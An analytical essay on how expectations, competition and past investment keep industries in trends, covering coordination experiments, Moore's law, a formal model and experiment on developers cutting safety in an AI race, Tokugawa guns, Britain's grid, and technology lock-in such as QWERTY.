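Theory leaves open what people will expect when either outcome is possible. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, put the question to students. As Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, describes the design, groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University each chose an "effort" from 1 to 7, without talking to one another. After each round they learned the lowest effort in the group, and each earned, in dollars,

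0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort) + 0.60

Each person got $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. Someone who chose 7 got only $0.10 if anyone else chose 1. Any effort level was an equilibrium if everyone chose it, and everyone would have been best off at 7. Choosing 1 is like going fast in the ten-firm game, because it pays the same whatever the others do.

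The students' first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72 per cent were choosing the lowest effort. The experimenters then removed the cost of effort, so that choosing 7 carried no risk, and by the fifth round 96 per cent were choosing it. When the experimenters restored the original costs, 84 per cent dropped to the lowest effort within five rounds, even though they had just seen nearly everyone choose 7 and seem to have understood the game. Crawford attributes this to strategic uncertainty, which is doubt about what others will do even when everybody knows the rules and the payoffs.

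Group size made a great difference. When the same students played in fixed pairs, 90 per cent reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When the pairs changed every round, there was no clear trend. Di Girolamo (2015) compared groups of three and six in a ten-round version of the game and also found that the smaller groups coordinated more easily. A stricter version of the ten-firm game, in which going slow pays 18 if every rival is slow and nothing otherwise, suggests why. To choose going slow, a firm with one rival would have to be 56 per cent confident that the rival would go slow too. With nine rivals who decide independently, it would have to be about 94 per cent confident of each.

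Groups can also get stuck when no single cautious person can ruin the result for everyone. The experimenters tested this with games in which pay depended on the group's median effort. Groups of nine nearly always settled within five or ten rounds at the median they had happened to start with, even though everyone would have earned more at the highest effort level.

### Committed minorities and outdated norms

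A few determined members might be able to change a group that won't change by itself. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs of participants proposed names for a pictured face. They earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The experimenters then introduced confederates who promoted a different one.

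In the five groups where confederates made up less than a quarter of the members, an average of only 6 per cent of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five where confederates made up 25 to 31 per cent, most of the others adopted it. In one matched pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

Centola and colleagues warn that 25 per cent is not a universal figure, and in the ten-firm game six committed firms are needed before the other four will follow. Part of the difference comes from what the players could see. Participants in the experiment saw only their own and their partners' choices, and a model in which they responded to roughly their last dozen meetings predicted 80 per cent of those choices. Someone who happened to meet several confederates in a row might switch and then influence others, whereas a firm that can watch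 all nine rivals doesn't depend on chance meetings.

The new name was no better than the old one, so these groups were not trying to escape from anything. The confederates also worked for the experimenters, so they had no livelihood at stake. By contrast, three firms that committed to going slow would earn 4 each while their rivals earned 10, and a fourth that joined them would earn only 6.

In *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments* (2021), James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler studied groups whose members' preferences gradually shifted until a norm that had once suited them no longer did. Anyone who departed from the norm was still penalised for being out of step, and many groups kept it. A model that compared the gain from changing with the penalty for standing out correctly predicted in 96 per cent of cases whether a group would abandon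 the norm.

Groups often remained stuck even when they could set the penalty for nonconformity themselves, because they set it too high. Most changed when the experimenters helped them reach a common understanding of what they would gain by changing. People playing for small sums differ from chip companies, but they got stuck even without the factories and patents that might otherwise explain why an industry doesn't change course.

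### Moore's law as an industrial requirement

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip had doubled about every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling period to about two years. The chip industry eventually did more than any other to turn this kind of prediction into a timetable.

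Different companies make the new circuit-printing machines, chemicals, measuring instruments and design software that a new generation of chips needs. A supplier that is ready two years early has nobody to sell to. If it is two years late, it can hold up the rest. The suppliers therefore all benefit from aiming at the same date, and the slowest one matters a great deal, as in the experiment on effort.

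From the early 1990s the American Semiconductor Industry Association published a roadmap for chip manufacturing, and its counterparts in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined later in the decade. The roadmap covered about fifteen years and was based on the assumption that chips would keep improving at roughly the established rate. Its tables were a very literal example of Van Lente and Rip's final step. They were headed "technology requirements" and listed what each part of the manufacturing process would have to achieve, and by when. Red cells marked the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet.

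Joly points out that the word "law" makes the predicted future seem inescapable, although people have to supply money and effort to keep the law true.

The last edition of the international roadmap appeared in 2016. The year before, Intel had acknowledged that its two-year cycle had stretched to about two and a half years. Further miniaturisation had become so expensive that only four companies still made the most advanced chips, down from roughly two dozen at the start of the century. With so few left, a shared public plan was less useful, and each company had more reason to keep its own plans private.

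The trend outlasted the roadmap. One of the four companies, GlobalFoundries, stopped developing the most advanced chips in 2018, and the other three carried on. Expectations may still have mattered, because much of the expectation survived the end of the roadmap. A successor roadmap with a wider scope followed, the remaining companies had plans of their own, and their customers still counted on better chips.

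### The wafer that nobody adopted

The same industry failed to continue a related trend. Chipmakers build many chips at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer, and for decades they had moved to larger wafers in steps, reaching a diameter of 300 mm around 2000. The next step was to be 450 mm, which would give each wafer

(450 ÷ 300)² = 2.25

times the area. In 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC, three of the largest chipmakers, announced that they would work towards having the new wafers ready for trial production by 2012. They later joined other companies in a development programme in New York State.

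To move to 450 mm wafers, the equipment makers would have had to redesign nearly every machine in a factory. Many remembered developing machines for 300 mm wafers years before customers bought them in quantity. This time only a handful of chipmakers would be large enough to need the new machines. In 2013 ASML, the leading maker of the machines that print circuits, suspended its work on 450 mm until demand was clearer. The chipmakers could hardly set a firm date without the equipment. The joint programme later wound down, and the industry stayed with 300 mm.

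A promise can have powerful backers and a detailed agenda and still not become a requirement if the companies that would have to pay for it don't expect to get their money back. The case may also be an example of expectations keeping an industry from changing, since each side waited for the other and the existing wafer size was the safe choice. But that interpretation assumes that the larger wafers would have paid off if everyone had adopted them. If the equipment makers were right to doubt this, the industry avoided an expensive mistake rather than failing to coordinate.

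### Ceruzzi's objection

In a 2005 essay, *Moore's Law and Technological Determinism*, the historian of computing Paul Ceruzzi argued that Moore's law was a real instance of technological determinism and should trouble historians who had rejected the idea. Chip capacity had grown at a remarkably steady rate for about forty years, and the political and economic upheavals of those years had hardly affected it. According to MacKenzie, the industry's own expectations helped keep the rate steady. A smooth growth curve is consistent with both views, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

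The early history gives Ceruzzi some support. Moore drew his original line through a few data points from before 1965, when there was no forecast to follow. After he predicted annual doubling, the industry failed to keep it up, and he had to revise the forecast. Both facts suggest that something besides the forecast set the pace.

The growth in research behind Moore's law is some evidence that shared expectations helped set its pace. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists, found that doubling the density of a chip took more than eighteen times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. It would be odd for research effort to grow by about the amount needed to keep the pace steady if technical logic alone had set that pace, but less odd if companies were working to a target. However, companies might also have increased their research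 because rivals were doing so, without anyone believing in a law, so these figures don't isolate the effect of belief.

To separate the two views, we would need cases in which the forecast changed while the technical possibilities and the competition stayed much the same. The roadmap's committees sometimes moved dates earlier or later, and these revisions may provide such cases. If suppliers changed their spending after a revision, before any new laboratory result could explain the change, that would support MacKenzie's account, whereas spending that followed laboratory results regardless of the revisions would support Ceruzzi's. We could also compare chips with a technology that had similar room for improvement and similar competition but no published forecast. On MacKenzie's account, that technology should have improved less regularly.

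Ceruzzi and MacKenzie may also be describing the same trend from different positions. In 2005 a maker of photographic film could do nothing about the falling price of digital memory, whether physics or chipmakers' expectations caused it. Ceruzzi could be right about the film maker's situation and MacKenzie about what kept the price falling.

### Changing beliefs together

If expectations alone hold a group in a bad equilibrium, a change in expectations can release it. A firm in the ten-firm game will go slow without a subsidy or threat of punishment once it is confident that at least six others will. But it matters how the beliefs change. Suppose an adviser privately proves to each firm that all ten would be better off going slow. The firms still won't slow down, because they already knew that and still don't know whether the others will act on it.

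Now suppose the ten directors meet and agree to slow down on the same day. Each hears the others agree, and knows that they heard it too. Each now has a reason to expect the rest to slow down, and so a reason to slow down too. A firm that broke the agreement would get 10 instead of 18, so the agreement needs no enforcement as long as the directors keep trusting one another to see this.

A common date for the change also matters. If the firms can change only one at a time, the first may lose too much while it waits for the others, and may need help even if it is sure they will follow.

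We can test whether a real trend is a trap of this kind by asking what a firm would do if it were certain that all its rivals were about to slow down. In the ten-firm game, it would slow down too. If a firm would instead use the chance to get ahead, it is in a prisoner's dilemma, and reassuring it about its rivals would not make it slow down.

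## How does competition punish the actor that stops?

A small change to the ten-firm game turns it into a prisoner's dilemma. A slow firm still gets 2 for each other firm that is slow. A fast firm, which previously got a flat 10, now always gets 5 more than it would have got by going slow, because it wins or keeps customers who would otherwise go to a rival. If *m* of the other nine firms are slow, a slow firm gets 2*m* and a fast firm gets 2*m* + 5.

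| Other firms going slow | Payoff from going slow | Payoff from going fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 11 |
| 6 | 12 | 17 |
| 9 | 18 | 23 |

Each firm gets 5 when all ten are fast and 18 when all ten are slow. Every firm would therefore gain 13 if they all slowed down together, yet going fast is the better choice in every row.

In the earlier version, a firm would slow down once it was confident enough that the others would. Here its confidence makes no difference. If it thinks each rival will go slow with probability *p*, it expects 18*p* from going slow and 18*p* + 5 from going fast, so going fast is better by 5 whatever the value of *p*. It gets 23 instead of 18 if all its rivals slow down, and 5 instead of 0 if none do. Even if the ten directors agree on a date to slow down and trust one another completely, each still has a reason to break the agreement.

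A firm that slows down alone also rewards its rivals for carrying on. It loses 5, and each of the other nine gains 2. Four firms could come out ahead by slowing down together, since each would get 6 instead of 5. But the other six would then get 13 each, so every firm would rather be one of the six.

Beliefs matter again if the firms play the game many times. Suppose they all agree to go slow, and to go fast for ever if anyone cheats. A cheat gets 23 once and 5 in every later round, where a firm that kept its word would have had 18 each time. If a firm values each round at a fraction *δ* of the one before, keeping the agreement pays when

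18/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 23 + 5*δ*/(1 − *δ*)

which works out at *δ* ≥ 5/18, or about 28 per cent. That is not a demanding figure. But the calculation assumes that the firms notice cheating within one round and that they would really carry out a threat that hurts all of them. It also assumes that there will be a later round. A firm that expects one lead to win it the whole market has little reason to fear what its rivals do afterwards.

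### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) is an early formal model of competition to build advanced AI. It assumes that the first such AI will be very powerful, so only the winner matters.

In the model, *n* teams compete. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Precautions therefore always slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

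A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *μ* is small, a team gets ahead mainly by cutting safety.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. In equilibrium all the teams choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. The cost is that its AI is now more likely to fail in the cases where it would have won anyway, which amounts to *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

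*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take every precaution. More rivals make the teams less careful because a team suffers from its own cuts in safety only if it wins. With many rivals it seldom wins, but cutting safety improves its chances by as much as it would with few.

With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If one team takes every precaution while the other stays at 0.5, the careful team wins only one race in eight, so its caution halves its expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.125. The chance of disaster falls only to about 44 per cent, because the less careful team usually wins.

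If both teams took every precaution, each would expect a payoff of 0.5 and there would be no disaster. But a team that secretly cut its safety level to 0.8 would raise its payoff to about 0.54, so an agreement to be safe would not hold without some way to check that both teams complied.

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to compensate by taking risks. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it can afford only as much safety as its lead allows. Call the lead *Δ*. To overtake, the second team has to cut its own safety to just under *s* − *Δ*, and it will do so if that is better for it than letting the leader win, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader prevents this by setting

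*s* = *Δ*/*e*

or by taking every precaution if its lead is larger than *e*. A leader with a rival close behind therefore takes few precautions.

Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when *μ* = 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
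| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger. Having fewer teams usually does too, but more teams can be safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. At *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 6, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from about 2.1 to 0.5 per cent. Public information can be safer than private information when both enmity and the importance of skill are low.

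These percentages are not estimates for any real race. In the model, teams choose their safety level once, no law or customer penalises a careless team, and precautions never improve what a team builds. A developer whose careful testing also improved its product would face a weaker trade-off, or none. But the model's teams cut safety even though they know the risks exactly and would all lose from a disaster, so a dangerous race doesn't require anyone to be ignorant or indifferent.

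### A race between volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested whether people behave like this by putting volunteers from an online research platform into a race for small sums of money. Each person played a company competing against one anonymous opponent. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

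In every round both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. The choices also earned money straight away, in experimental units worth two pence each:

| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied shared them. Only a winner who had made unsafe choices could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the proportion of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafely, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

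Unlike in the ten-firm game, two unsafe players earned more in each round than two safe ones, so any shared loss had to come from setbacks. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who were always safe would get 59 units each. Two who were always unsafe could expect about 61 each when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 27 when it was 60 and 7 when it was 90. They were in a trap only at the two higher risk levels, because a player who expected a safe rival could do very well by cutting corners just once. Even with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, one unsafe round in nine won the whole prize at a risk of only 10 per cent, for an expected payoff of about 99 units.

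Participants chose the unsafe option in 64 per cent of decisions when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and in about 56 per cent when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and that people more willing to gamble in a separate task would make more unsafe choices. The results supported neither prediction.

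The clearest of the other patterns was that people tended to choose unsafe right after their rival did. In the simpler analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice more than doubled when the rival had just chosen unsafe. In a model that allowed each pair its own general level of unsafe play, the estimate was smaller and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so some of the apparent response to the rival may reflect differences between pairs. People who began with an unsafe choice were also somewhat more likely to make unsafe choices later.

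The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen safe in the previous round, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe, but this effect was barely significant in one full version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in the other (*p* = 0.113). It did not appear after the player had chosen unsafe. The rules may also have encouraged the switch, because a player who was going to lose could collect the higher payment for unsafe choices without risking a setback, whereas a real company that is behind can still cause an accident.

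Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. When this tendency was strong, the most successful strategy at the lowest risk was to always make the unsafe choice. At 60 per cent risk, it was to open with an unsafe choice and then copy the rival's last move, and at 90 per cent it was to open safely and then copy. But the simulation matched the volunteers best when the tendency was very weak, so copying success explains only a little of what the volunteers did.

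The experiment is evidence that people will take risks in a race even if they have no special taste for risk. We cannot tell from it how much of this competition caused, because there was no comparison group without a rival. Unlike two strangers playing for twenty minutes, firms and states have laws and reputations to consider, they can talk to each other, and their accidents hurt people outside the race. Some of these differences would probably make them more careful than the volunteers, but a state that fears for its survival has far more at stake than a volunteer playing for a bonus of a few pounds.

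### What competition selects

In these games the players are fixed and a loser only gets a low score, but over a longer period competition also affects which players remain. Suppose five of the ten firms go fast and five go slow. The fast ones get 15 each and the slow ones 8. The gap is 7 in any mixed group, so investors will tend to move their money to the fast firms, and managers of slow firms will be under pressure to copy them. As more firms go fast, everyone's profits fall towards 5, but at every stage the fast firms look more successful.

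Dafoe explains large historical patterns with a theory of selection he calls military-economic adaptationism. Like any such theory, it needs three conditions. Groups must differ in the technologies they use or in how they organise themselves around them. These differences must affect how well the groups do in economic or military competition, and the competition must be severe enough to matter. Successful arrangements must also last and spread, whether because the groups that have them grow or conquer others, or because other groups copy them.

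If these conditions hold, a technology that gives a competitive advantage will tend to spread even if most people dislike what it does to their lives. That could explain why farming took over even though it apparently harmed people's health and welfare. Farming societies could feed more people on the same land and so field more soldiers. The theory also implies that people stay free to choose in matters that don't affect competition, and that they have more freedom in general when competition is weak.

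Competition can push actors to adopt a technology without destroying any of them. Dafoe uses the term "vicarious selection" for cases where actors adopt what they expect competition to reward before it forces them to. A general staff studies other countries' wars and buys the weapons that won them. A manager installs machines because firms without them have closed in another town. The change can then be quick and peaceful, so an observer may find hardly any failed firms or conquered states.

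Vicarious selection also links competition to shared expectations, because actors respond to what they think competition will reward, and they can be wrong. If fear of rivals leads every firm in an industry to mechanise, nobody will find out whether a firm that refused would have survived. Testing whether competition really punishes those who stop therefore requires finding actors who did stop, or periods when the pressure was low.

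### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Dafoe's example of low competitive pressure is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 until 1868. Japanese armies had used guns on a large scale in the sixteenth-century civil wars. On Dafoe's account, Japan largely gave them up once it was at peace and cut off from most foreign rivals. It rearmed quickly after an American naval squadron arrived in 1853 and demanded that it open its ports.

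This version of the story comes from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), by Noel Perrin, a professor of English, and historians of Japan have rejected much of it. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) collects their findings. People of all classes owned guns throughout the period, and villagers often had more than the warriors. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had over a thousand guns and the warriors about two hundred. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. Villagers used their guns to hunt and to keep boar and deer off their crops.

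The Japanese largely stopped shooting at each other. Historians describe an informal understanding that lords and protesting villagers would not fire on each other. An ordinance of 1610 also threatened to wipe out any village that fought over land or water with bows, spears or guns. Enomoto argues that villagers had less need to carry weapons once they could rely on the domain for security.

The correction damages Dafoe's example, but the mechanism may still hold. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021) quotes the historian Peter Lorge, who says that Perrin was simply wrong and that peace had made the gunpowder revolution irrelevant. The historian Conrad Totman wrote in a review of Perrin's book that guns "went out of style because war ended". Both explanations fit the idea that military technology stagnates without military competition. The type of gun in use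 is better evidence for this idea than the number of owners. Flintlocks, which replaced matchlocks in European armies, had reached Japan by 1643 but remained curiosities and diplomatic gifts there for two centuries.

Peace was only one cause, though. The shogunate also controlled gunsmiths closely and required its approval for their orders, so a lord who wanted better guns would have had trouble getting them. It could maintain these rules because it had beaten its domestic rivals and no foreign power was pressing it, and the rules in turn kept competition weak. But foreign powers were not subject to them. When foreign warships came, the shogunate had to let the domains rearm, and in 1868 an alliance led by two of them, with modern Western rifles, helped to overthrow it.

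### Linking Britain's power stations

Dafoe's other example is Britain's electricity supply. He argues that war forced a change that peacetime interests had blocked. According to *How the world's first electric grid was built*, a history in the magazine Works in Progress that draws on the historian Leslie Hannah, London alone had 50 supply systems in 1918, with 24 voltages and ten frequencies. Equipment designed for one system often didn't work on another.

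During the First World War, munitions factories needed more power, the price of coal more than doubled, and factories that had run their own generators asked to join the public supply. Demand grew more in four years than in the previous thirty-two. Because there weren't enough new generators, some municipal suppliers connected their systems so they could back each other up.

So far the case fits Dafoe's theory well, but the linking didn't go far. Parliament rejected compulsion after the war. The government appointed the Electricity Commissioners in 1919 to co-ordinate the industry, but Science Museum Group's *Electricity Commissioners* notes that they could only try to persuade suppliers to co-operate. Companies were reluctant to work with competitors, and local councils didn't want to lose jobs and revenue to their neighbours. According to Western Power Distribution's *World War One and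 the electricity network*, suppliers in the four regions that the company later served set up only two joint authorities. An official inquiry in 1925 found that no more than about 50 of 438 generating stations were of a suitable size and efficiency.

A peacetime Act of 1926 led to the national grid by creating a Central Electricity Board, which built more than 4,000 miles of transmission lines and began operating the network in 1933. The gain was large, as spare generating plant fell from 80 per cent to about 15 per cent by 1938, according to *Principles for the formulation of policy for the Electricity System*, from the Scottish engineering institution IESIS.

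Decades of competition between electricity suppliers had produced many incompatible systems. Connecting them would have been best for the country, but a supplier that linked up with its neighbours might have lost business to them. The pressure to connect came from competition between countries, and it fell on the government, while suppliers hardly felt it until Parliament acted.

Historians disagree about why Parliament acted. Coleman argues in the doctoral thesis *Security of Supply* (2019) that the main motive for state control was to secure the energy supply of the nation, including its armed forces. Coleman is replying to Hannah and Thomas Hughes, another historian of electricity, who both attributed the grid to economic and technical efficiency.

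Dafoe's theory fits either account of why Britain built its grid. If Hannah and Hughes are right, Britain was responding to economic competition at a time when it used less electricity per person than Germany or the United States. If Coleman is right, the government was preparing for the next war, which would be vicarious selection. But if Britain had never built a grid, someone could have said that competition was too weak. The grid therefore gives the theory little support, since the theory could also have explained its absence.

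### The limits of selection

Dafoe concedes that a loose version of his theory could explain any outcome by finding some competitive advantage in whatever happened to spread. Biologists have long complained that adaptationist stories do the same thing, assuming that every feature of an animal must be useful and then inventing a use for it.

Testing the theory requires measuring the strength of competition separately from the outcome and saying in advance which technology should win. If the theory is right, countries that faced dangerous neighbours adopted new weapons sooner than equally rich countries that didn't, and firms in protected markets mechanised more slowly than firms with many rivals. A single case can't establish this, because peace, regulation and isolation all changed together in Japan, as did war, coal prices and politics in Britain.

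Dafoe also concedes that selection weakens where laws and norms set the rules of competition. Companies don't usually win by burning down each other's factories, for example, because the law punishes arson and customers would object. In the new version of the ten-firm game, a fine of 6 for going fast would make going slow the best choice for every firm, whatever the others did. The firms would still compete, but on something other than speed.

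A rule like this works only on actors who cannot escape it. The shogunate could restrict gunsmiths in Japan but not in the countries whose warships eventually arrived. Parliament could compel every electricity supplier in Britain but had no say over how Germany organised its industry. Competition between states is therefore much harder to regulate than competition between firms within one state. A government that could easily stop its own companies may still choose not to because it fears another country's companies.

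## How does past investment make a trend harder to leave?

An actor with no rivals to fear may still have a plant to run and loans to repay. It isn't obvious why past investment should make a trend harder to leave. Money that can't be recovered is a sunk cost, and a rational owner should ignore it and compare only what each option will cost from now on. Continuing a project because so much has already gone into it is the sunk-cost fallacy.

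The rule is sound, but an owner who follows it will often keep the existing plant. Suppose a company can make electricity with an old technology for 60 a year, 40 for the plant and 20 for fuel and staff. An alternative costs 50 a year in total, so a company that hasn't built anything yet should choose it. Once the company has built the old kind of plant, it owes the 40 whether or not it switches.

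| | Avoidable cost of the old technology | Avoidable cost of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Before building | 60 | 50 |
| While the old plant works | 20 | 50 |
| When the old plant wears out | 60 | 50 |

Keeping the plant now saves the company 30 a year. This calculation ignores the 40 already spent, as the rule on sunk costs requires. The company would commit the sunk cost fallacy if the full cost of the alternative fell below the plant's running cost of 20 and it still kept the plant going to avoid having wasted the money.

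*Path Dependence* describes persistence caused by durable equipment as the most trivial kind, because it lasts only as long as the equipment. It is also a poor explanation of a trend in which a technology keeps improving, since a company whose old plant still works has less reason to buy a better one. Past investment sustains such a trend when it makes further investment in the same technology cheaper. Suppose a company's site, permits and trained staff suit only the old technology and cut the cost of a replacement plant of that kind from 60 to 45. The company will then build the old kind again, and it will have the same advantage next time.

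### What holds an owner in place

A plant is easier for its owner to give up if somebody else has a use for it. If the company could lease its plant out for 35 a year, running it would cost 20 plus the 35 in lost rent, or 55 in total, so the alternative would again be cheaper at 50. Equipment that can do only one job can't be leased out for another use.

Debt doesn't change the comparison between 20 and 50, because the repayments fall due either way, but it can decide whether the company survives. If the company sells its electricity for 70 a year, it makes

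70 − 20 − 40 = 10

by running the old plant. It would lose 20 a year by switching and 40 by closing down, whereas a company that had never borrowed could close at no loss. Even bankruptcy might not stop the plant. Anyone who bought it cheaply from the lenders could run it for 20 a year and make a good profit.

Investment in skills can tie a company to its existing products, just as investment in machines can. The American inventor Elmer Sperry, who developed a gyrocompass for ships, needed manufacturers for his inventions. Hughes (1991) recounts in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* that Sperry rarely found an established firm that would give up products in which it had invested much skill, knowledge and capital. He often had to set up a new business instead.

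A compatibility standard can outlast all the equipment that uses it. No equipment from the early nineteenth-century railways is still in service, but their most common gauge is. Railways almost never replace their rails and wheels at the same time, so whichever they replace has to fit the other. They therefore don't get the free choice that a power company has when its plant wears out. Spain's different gauge has become more of a nuisance as its economy has integrated with the rest of Europe's, but the estimated $5 billion cost of converting it has kept it in place.

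An owner who stays for any of these reasons may be acting rationally. Politics can also make a trend harder to leave, because people whose income depends on a technology can defend the rules that protect it. Britain's small coal wagons survived until the middle of the twentieth century, although the historian Peter Scott estimated that larger, modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent. Collieries and traders owned many of the old wagons, and the law required the railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay their owners high compensation. The railways would also have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone. Replacing them would have returned about 24 per cent a year to society as a whole, but it would not have been profitable for the railways. The old wagons disappeared only after the government had nationalised both the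 railways and the mines.

In *Understanding carbon lock-in*, Unruh (2000) describes how fossil-fuel technologies and the institutions that govern them developed together, and how each now helps keep the other in place.

Errors of judgement are harder to identify from outside, since a manager who doesn't want to admit a mistake will usually cite costs. One test is to imagine a new owner who gets the plant for nothing and has no reputation tied to it. If that owner would also run the plant, its running costs are enough to explain why it stays open. If the new owner would close it, politics, pride or the sunk-cost fallacy probably explains why it is still running.

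### Hughes's technological momentum

Hughes also studied electricity supply, where many of these ties formed around the same technology. He treated it as a system that included turbines and transmission lines as well as utility managers, university engineering departments, investment banks, regulators and public opinion. He wrote that such systems "do not become autonomous; they acquire momentum" (quoted in Fandom's *The Social Construction of Facts and Artifacts*, a set of online reading notes).

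Hughes took the comparison with physical momentum fairly literally. A system's mass is its equipment together with the organisations and people committed to it, its direction is its goals, and its velocity is its rate of growth. People outside a young system can shape it easily. Once it has grown, it does more to shape its surroundings, because universities train people for it, banks lend on the assumption that it will continue, and regulators write rules around it.

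MacKenzie objects that no technology has momentum of its own, and an electricity system would stop without new money and new engineers every year. Hughes's idea of momentum still holds if it means that many people have separate reasons to keep pushing in the same direction, so a reformer who removes one reason leaves the others in place.

### Arthur's competing technologies

Hughes's account starts with a system that is already growing, whereas the economist Brian Arthur asked how one of two rival technologies comes to dominate in the first place. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagined two equally common types of adopter. R-types prefer technology A and S-types prefer technology B, but both get more out of a technology that many people have already adopted, for example because experience has improved it. This effect is called increasing returns to adoption.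 People arrive in random order, need one of the technologies immediately, and choose whichever is worth more to them at that moment.

In a small version of the model, an R-type values technology A at 10 and B at 8, while an S-type values A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. Suppose the first seven people arrive in the order R, S, R, R, R, S, S.

| Adopter | Type | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | A's lead afterwards |
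|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 10 | 8 | A | 1 |
| 2 | S | 9 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | R | 11 | 9 | A | 1 |
| 4 | R | 12 | 9 | A | 2 |
| 5 | R | 13 | 9 | A | 3 |
| 6 | S | 12 | 11 | A | 4 |
| 7 | S | 13 | 11 | A | 5 |

The sixth adopter prefers B but chooses A, because A's lead now exceeds 2, the strength of an S-type's preference for B. Everyone who comes later also chooses A, extending its lead. If the same seven people had arrived with the three S-types first, B would have led by 3 when the first R-type arrived, and all seven would have chosen B.

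Until one technology leads by three, each adoption is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. One technology eventually gets that lead, after nine adoptions on average. If each earlier adopter added only 0.1 to a technology's value, the lead would have to pass 20, which would take 441 adoptions on average. Someone who knew everybody's tastes could predict that one technology would take the market but not which one.

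Lock-in depends on increasing returns to adoption. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as the best dam sites are used up, and technologies with rising costs like this tend to share a market regardless of the order in which people adopt them. Rival technologies can also coexist if the benefits of further adoption level off early enough. Arthur (1989) adds in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that lock-in can get worse when adopters correctly anticipate what later adopters will choose.

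### The QWERTY dispute

Neither of these technologies is better for everyone, so their adopters have not necessarily made a mistake. Arthur showed in another version of the model, where everyone has the same tastes, that a group could settle on the worse technology. Technology A is worth 10 at first and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B is worth 4 at first but gains 0.3. The first person chooses A, which makes A still more attractive to the second, and nobody ever tries B. A hundred people get a total of 1,495 from A, but would have got 1,885 from B.

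The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that somebody could profit from preventing this. A supplier who owned B could sell it below cost to the first twenty or so customers, then recover the money by charging later customers more. In this example, discounts totalling just over 63 would establish B. The supplier would have to act early, because once fifty people had chosen A, the discounts needed would exceed 207. Liebowitz and Margolis concluded that an inferior technology will rarely survive if people can foresee a better one and coordinate a move to it for less than the move is worth, and they said nobody had demonstrated a real case.

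Their main target was the QWERTY keyboard, named after the first six letters on its top row. Its designers arranged the keys partly to stop an early typewriter from jamming. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that QWERTY won because typing schools happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on it first. Offices then bought the machines that trained typists could use, and learners chose the keyboard that offices had. On David's account, this kept the Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s from replacing it, though experiments had found Dvorak to be much more efficient. Arthur's 1983 paper repeats a report that Dvorak was 35 per cent faster.

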